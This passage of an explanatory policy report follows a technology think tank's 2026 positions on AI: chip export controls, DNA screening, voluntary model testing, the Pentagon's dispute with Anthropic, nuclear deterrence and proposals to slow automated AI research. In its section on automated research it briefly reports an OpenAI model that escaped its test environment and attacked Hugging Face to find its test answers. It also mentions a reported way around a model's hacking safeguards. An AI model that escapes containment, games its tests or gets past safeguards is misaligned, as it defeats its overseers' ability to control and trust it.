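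Castro, who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, goes further. He thinks sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help Chinese ones, and he prefers targeted enforcement. He also objects that letting Congress block sales would create political uncertainty even for exports that comply with every rule.

The usual worry about export controls is that lost sales mean less money for research. For chips, the shortage that Hammond described in 2024 is a good reply while it lasts, but it doesn't help ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. King and Hammond rightly argue that common rules would be fairer to American toolmakers, but ASML would still lose the money, and its research is the source of the West's strongest advantage over China.

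A ban could also help Chinese toolmakers by giving them a captive market. Factories that cannot buy from ASML would have to buy local machines, even poor ones, and their orders would fund improvements. Supporters of a ban can reply that Beijing is already steering demand toward its own suppliers. According to Castro, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centers in November 2025 to use domestic AI chips, and later discouraged purchases of the H200. But those examples concern chips, and Castro uses them to argue that American bans would push Chinese companies, which still want Nvidia's products, toward the domestic suppliers Beijing favors. The captive-market objection is weaker for lithography, because no Chinese company can yet make comparable machines at scale, but it gets stronger if Chinese toolmakers can keep buying foreign parts.

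Allies object to the pressure itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners. King and Hammond would answer that the bill puts diplomacy first and that allies have had since 2022 to close the gap. They openly acknowledge the threat behind the deadline and think it makes diplomacy credible. The threat might well work on the Dutch, but it would also confirm the European fear that Washington will use any dependence on American technology as leverage, and that makes the American AI stack harder to sell.

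Finally, controls might only delay China. Hammond argued in 2024 that a modest delay could be decisive if AGI-like systems arrive this decade. If progress is slower, China may have time to build its own supply chain, and the US will have lost customers and goodwill for a temporary lead. The controls' value therefore depends a good deal on when powerful AI arrives, which neither side can know.

### The Nvidia affair

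Chip smuggling became a national scandal in November 2026. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and Beijing calls the spying allegations baseless. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has accused Jensen Huang of breaking export control law, but as of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings over Megaspeed, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

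On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers that then sell to data centers. Nvidia first became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

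The admission supports Hammond's 2024 warning about leaks, though nobody has established how many chips reached China through Megaspeed. It is less useful for choosing between remedies. Commerce Department inspectors had reportedly found boxed Nvidia hardware at a Malaysian site in 2024, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed into the following year. Location checks might have alerted officials sooner, but officials were slow to act on the warning they already had. That delay fits both Castro's argument for better enforcement and Hammond's original request for a larger BIS.

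### The three bills in the defense package

The affair has helped the bills. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three export control bills to the final package. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the terms could still change.

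| Bill | House Foreign Affairs Committee vote | Terms reported on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2 | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | 42–0 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | 36–8 | Limits on equipment sales; 150 days for allies to align; US permission needed to service restricted tools in China |

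These terms give Hammond much of what he asked for, with two important concessions. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a licence requirement, so ASML could still service machines in China with Washington's approval. The H200 could apparently still be sold to China case by case, although, according to the August letter, legal sales like these worsen the chip shortage in the United States.

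## Which safety measures FAI's writers accept in a race

In 2026, FAI's writers campaigned for one mandatory safety measure, welcomed several voluntary ones and fought others. Chip controls mainly burden China and the companies that sell to it, but safety rules can burden American AI developers, which gives people who want the US to win the race a reason to oppose them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

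In June 2026, Graves, Ball and Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at FAI, led an open letter asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, as a measure against biological weapons. The signers of the letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with executives of companies that make synthetic DNA. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the Institute for Progress was the other main organizer.

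A laboratory can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence it wants. Scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from such strands more than twenty years ago, so sellers are well placed to stop someone trying to make a weapon. Under the proposal, sellers would check each order for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate. Makers of synthesis machines would have similar duties. Companies would also keep records, so that if a buyer split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and screening missed them, investigators could trace them later.

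The signers think AI makes screening more urgent. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties, and that knowledge could help people who lack the training. But the signers call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and would want screening whatever one thinks of AI. Many of the largest sellers already screen voluntarily, so a law would mostly affect those that don't.

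Wentzel told Fortune (2026) that the idea was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Republican Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a bill, though it was moving slowly in June. Screening would also cost AI developers almost nothing, since the DNA companies would do it.

### Testing models without licensing them

In the Foundation for American Innovation's letter for the second quarter of 2026, Graves summarized Ball's view that the government should test frontier models for catastrophic cyber and biological capabilities under voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. That quarter it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which by Graves's count gave it agreements with all five leading American labs. The White House also set up a voluntary framework that lets developers share a model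 for national security review up to 30 days before release.

Ball opposes turning such reviews into a licence, an idea known as an "FDA for AI" because a drug company can't sell a new drug until that agency approves it. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can decline a test or release the model whatever the testers find. Companies avoid a wait of unknown length and the government still learns what the models can do, but it can't act on a bad result. That is a serious weakness if a test finds something dangerous and the developer disagrees.

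Ball wants AI to be regulated, but lightly. A 2026 article he wrote for The Economist was titled "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch", and Graves notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, is structured like one Ball proposed. The draft also includes a request for $100 million for CAISI, in line with Daniel King's recommendations.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar outside FAI, writes in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that the money matters because people who can test advanced models are in high demand and need expensive equipment. Frazier is more open than Ball to mandatory vetting, provided that Congress creates it and sets expiry dates. He thinks the president has no legal basis for imposing it alone.

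Some of FAI's research fellows want CAISI to do more than test. In a comment that Graves described in FAI's first-quarter letter (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), King, Blaine Dillingham and Soham Mehta proposed a standard way to decide who gets access to the strongest AI hacking tools. They also proposed a technical design for overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) while they run, intervening when necessary, and reporting incidents.

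### A rule that might explain the choices

Dillingham and Hammond titled their 2026 piece on another federal proposal "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster". They and four other FAI writers also criticized a proposed contract clause for every federal agency that buys AI through the government's largest commercial marketplace. They said it tried to solve too many problems at once, regardless of use or risk. Ball urged the Justice Department to challenge a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", which he thinks imports the European Union's AI rules.

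The evidence on whether FAI's writers would accept a pause is weaker. Drayson reports that, at a staged debate in Chicago, Dillingham argued against pausing frontier development. Debaters are often assigned a side, and Drayson does not say whether Dillingham chose this one, so the debate does not prove Dillingham's own view or FAI's.

FAI's writers seem to accept a measure if it targets a specific catastrophe and places little burden on American developers. This rule is inferred from their choices, and none of them seems to have stated it. DNA screening and voluntary testing meet both conditions. Licensing may target a specific catastrophe but could delay every new model, and the procurement clause and the Colorado law are too broad to meet the first condition.

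Most of the same cases also fit a less flattering rule, that FAI's writers accept what the leading AI companies accept. The heads of several labs signed the DNA letter, their companies agreed to the testing, and some of those companies give FAI money. The two rules conflict only when a lab wants a stricter measure than FAI's writers do, or when a measure aimed at a real danger puts a heavy burden on a lab.

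### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would either force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for commandeering vital goods, or label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force other contractors to stop using Claude in their government work.

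Graves and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, responded on the day of the deadline with a post, *FAI Experts* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), that mostly collects arguments Ball and Hammond had already made. Ball thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to expel and the other as an asset too important to lose. He warned that the label would make investors doubt whether Anthropic was worth funding, and he said the Pentagon was trying to escape terms it had freely signed. Hammond called the use of emergency powers a "soft nationalization", but he thought the dispute arose because neither side trusted the other to use or supply the technology properly.

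Graves and Bodach end by arguing that either penalty would threaten American leadership in frontier AI, and they urge both sides to settle. They do not say whether Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance were right.

The Pentagon went ahead with the label in March, and Anthropic sued. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, and Sam Roland filed a brief supporting the company's request for an emergency stay. They argued that the government can't exclude any American company from contracts on security grounds without first following the process Congress set.

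The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and a federal appeals court accepted that argument in September. A court in California had already found that a parallel label, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The government's argument weakens the charge of contradiction, because a supplier can be both vital and unreliable, and the combination is worse than either alone. Ball himself pointed out that Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks and that the Pentagon had no backup. But every AI developer can influence the models it trains, so the government's argument could apply to any company that disagrees with the Pentagon.

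The proposed rule correctly predicts FAI's opposition, since the label addressed no particular catastrophe and could cost Anthropic a great deal. But it doesn't explain Hwang and Roland's reason, which was how the government made its decision. That objection would hold even if the danger were real and the cost small.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June the government did have a specific danger in mind. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to stop users from using Mythos's powerful hacking abilities. Officials learned of a way around the safeguards, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

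Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. Lawyers could find authority for the order, though Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the facts were unclear.

Ball called the order "simply cartoonish". He could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but he found the policy incoherent either way, because the administration was willing to let China buy advanced chips while barring Britain from the best American models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* also reports his objection and notes that many close allies were already using Mythos to find security flaws.

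Hammond's approach to the race would be the opposite, keeping chips from China and selling models to allies. The order also undermined the plan to make allies depend on American AI. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, the economist Martin Chorzempa said the fear of losing access was "a big advantage to open models", many of which are Chinese. Kerry (2026) made a similar point in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, published by Brookings.

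The government lifted the controls after about two weeks, but Fortune (2026) described what remained as "essentially a licensing regime". Graves had counted the voluntary framework as progress for Ball's ideas because the White House expressly declined to require a licence. The June order showed that the government could still stop a release, with less warning than a licensing law would give, so a developer might reasonably prefer a law with deadlines and a right of appeal.

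Anthropic seems to have drawn that conclusion. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process, a stronger power than Ball's voluntary agreements provide. So on this question, an AI company that funds FAI wants more regulation than FAI's best-known writer on the subject does, which doesn't fit the less flattering rule.

### Whether a large lead is safe

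Most of FAI's work on China assumes that a bigger American lead is better. Govind "Vinny" Pimpale (2026), a research fellow, gives a reason to doubt this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The paper starts from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker.

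To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, before the other side could fire, and then shoot down any missiles that survived and were launched. Pimpale thinks cost is a bigger obstacle to this than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors has to spend ten times as much as its opponent and would lose the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the opponent's missiles still cost $1 million, the opponent would have to spend ten times as much instead.

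Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by automating most of the engineering and office work. A leading country could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to strike. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could do all this in two to five years.

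The numbers do not quite support the forecast. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile, and the example needs a hundredfold saving. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, manufacturing and components would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale argues that they could, since a $100,000 navigation sensor may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, but this is the most speculative step.

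However, the argument holds even if a first strike could not succeed. A country that merely expects to lose its deterrent has reason to build more weapons, put them on higher alert, sabotage its rival's AI training or, at worst, attack data centers. It also has reason to act early, before the gap becomes too large to close. A very effective chip embargo could therefore make China more dangerous for some years, even if it left the US stronger in the end.

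Pimpale does not conclude that the US should give up its lead, and writes that a country with that much power could "credibly threaten to win just about any war". Some readers will take that as a reason to race harder. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the export strategy that FAI published, said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, even a large advantage in AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another. If deterrence does survive, the lead is safer to hold but worth less than the race argument assumes.

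### Automated research and the calls to slow down

The length of any lead may depend on whether AI can take over AI research. If each model can help design a better one, progress might speed up sharply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Hammond wrote about this in a 2026 piece for a University of Cambridge program, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* lists as "What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?"

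Hammond takes the danger seriously. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (August 2026), he compares the state of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) to Goethe's poem about an enchanted broom that floods a house because the apprentice can't stop it. He was thinking of recent cases in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to its test, and agents were loose on the internet for six days before anyone noticed.

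In November FAI renamed its AI program "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, called AI that automates its own research "an urgent question of national readiness". He also warned against letting untested agents into government systems because they might have "secret loyalties". Writing in Politico in 2023, he had proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. His November announcement is about preparing policymakers, and it doesn't call for such a project or take a position on how fast the research should go.

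That last question had become the main dispute about AI in Washington. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

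The Institute for Progress, Graves's partner on the DNA letter, examined the employees' case in a report. It found evidence of rapid progress toward automated research, but much less understanding of how much such research would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation.

Opponents reply that slowing down helps China. Leavy (2026) makes this argument against Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to a Reuters report cited in Qi's (2026) *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. If Chinese labs are only months behind and keep going at full speed, even a short American slowdown could let them catch up.

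But pacing is milder than the moratorium Johnson had in mind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed, perhaps by capping the compute labs use for it, while people go on using AI. Parrack thinks the US can do this without losing its lead because its real advantage is not a few months' lead in research but having about nine times China's compute, which would take China years to match. Even if Chinese labs caught up on methods, American companies could run far more AI. King and Hammond's estimates imply a ratio of about five, which is still large.

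This reply makes chip controls more valuable, since the US can slow down safely only while China is short of chips. But it is weaker if the first country to automate research gains a permanent lead, because then a few months might matter more than the number of chips. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds the condition that Washington must seriously try to secure matching restraint from Beijing.

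No FAI writer appears to have publicly adopted either reply to the pacing proposals. Hammond's work could be used to support both. His 2024 argument that a modest setback to China could be decisive suggests that an American setback could be too, but his emphasis on compute supports Parrack. He also joined a Washington panel on whether to slow AI down, but Drayson's account does not record which side he took. Ball remarked in June that people worried about existential risk might welcome the ban on Anthropic's models because it could slow development. He objected to the ban as an arbitrary order against one company, which doesn't show what he thinks of a coordinated slowdown.

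FAI's writers have been more supportive of talking to Beijing. In October its newsletter ran an article titled "The U.S.-China Hotline for Super Intelligence Is a Great Step Forward". After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, the Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though the warning did not call for a slowdown.

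Neither country gives up much by setting up a hotline, and a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons restricts both about equally. Pimpale's analysis suggests that limits on compute, satellites or interceptors would be much harder to agree on, because the leading country would give up the most. An American government that expects its lead to grow has little reason to sign such an agreement, and the Chinese government has little reason to wait.
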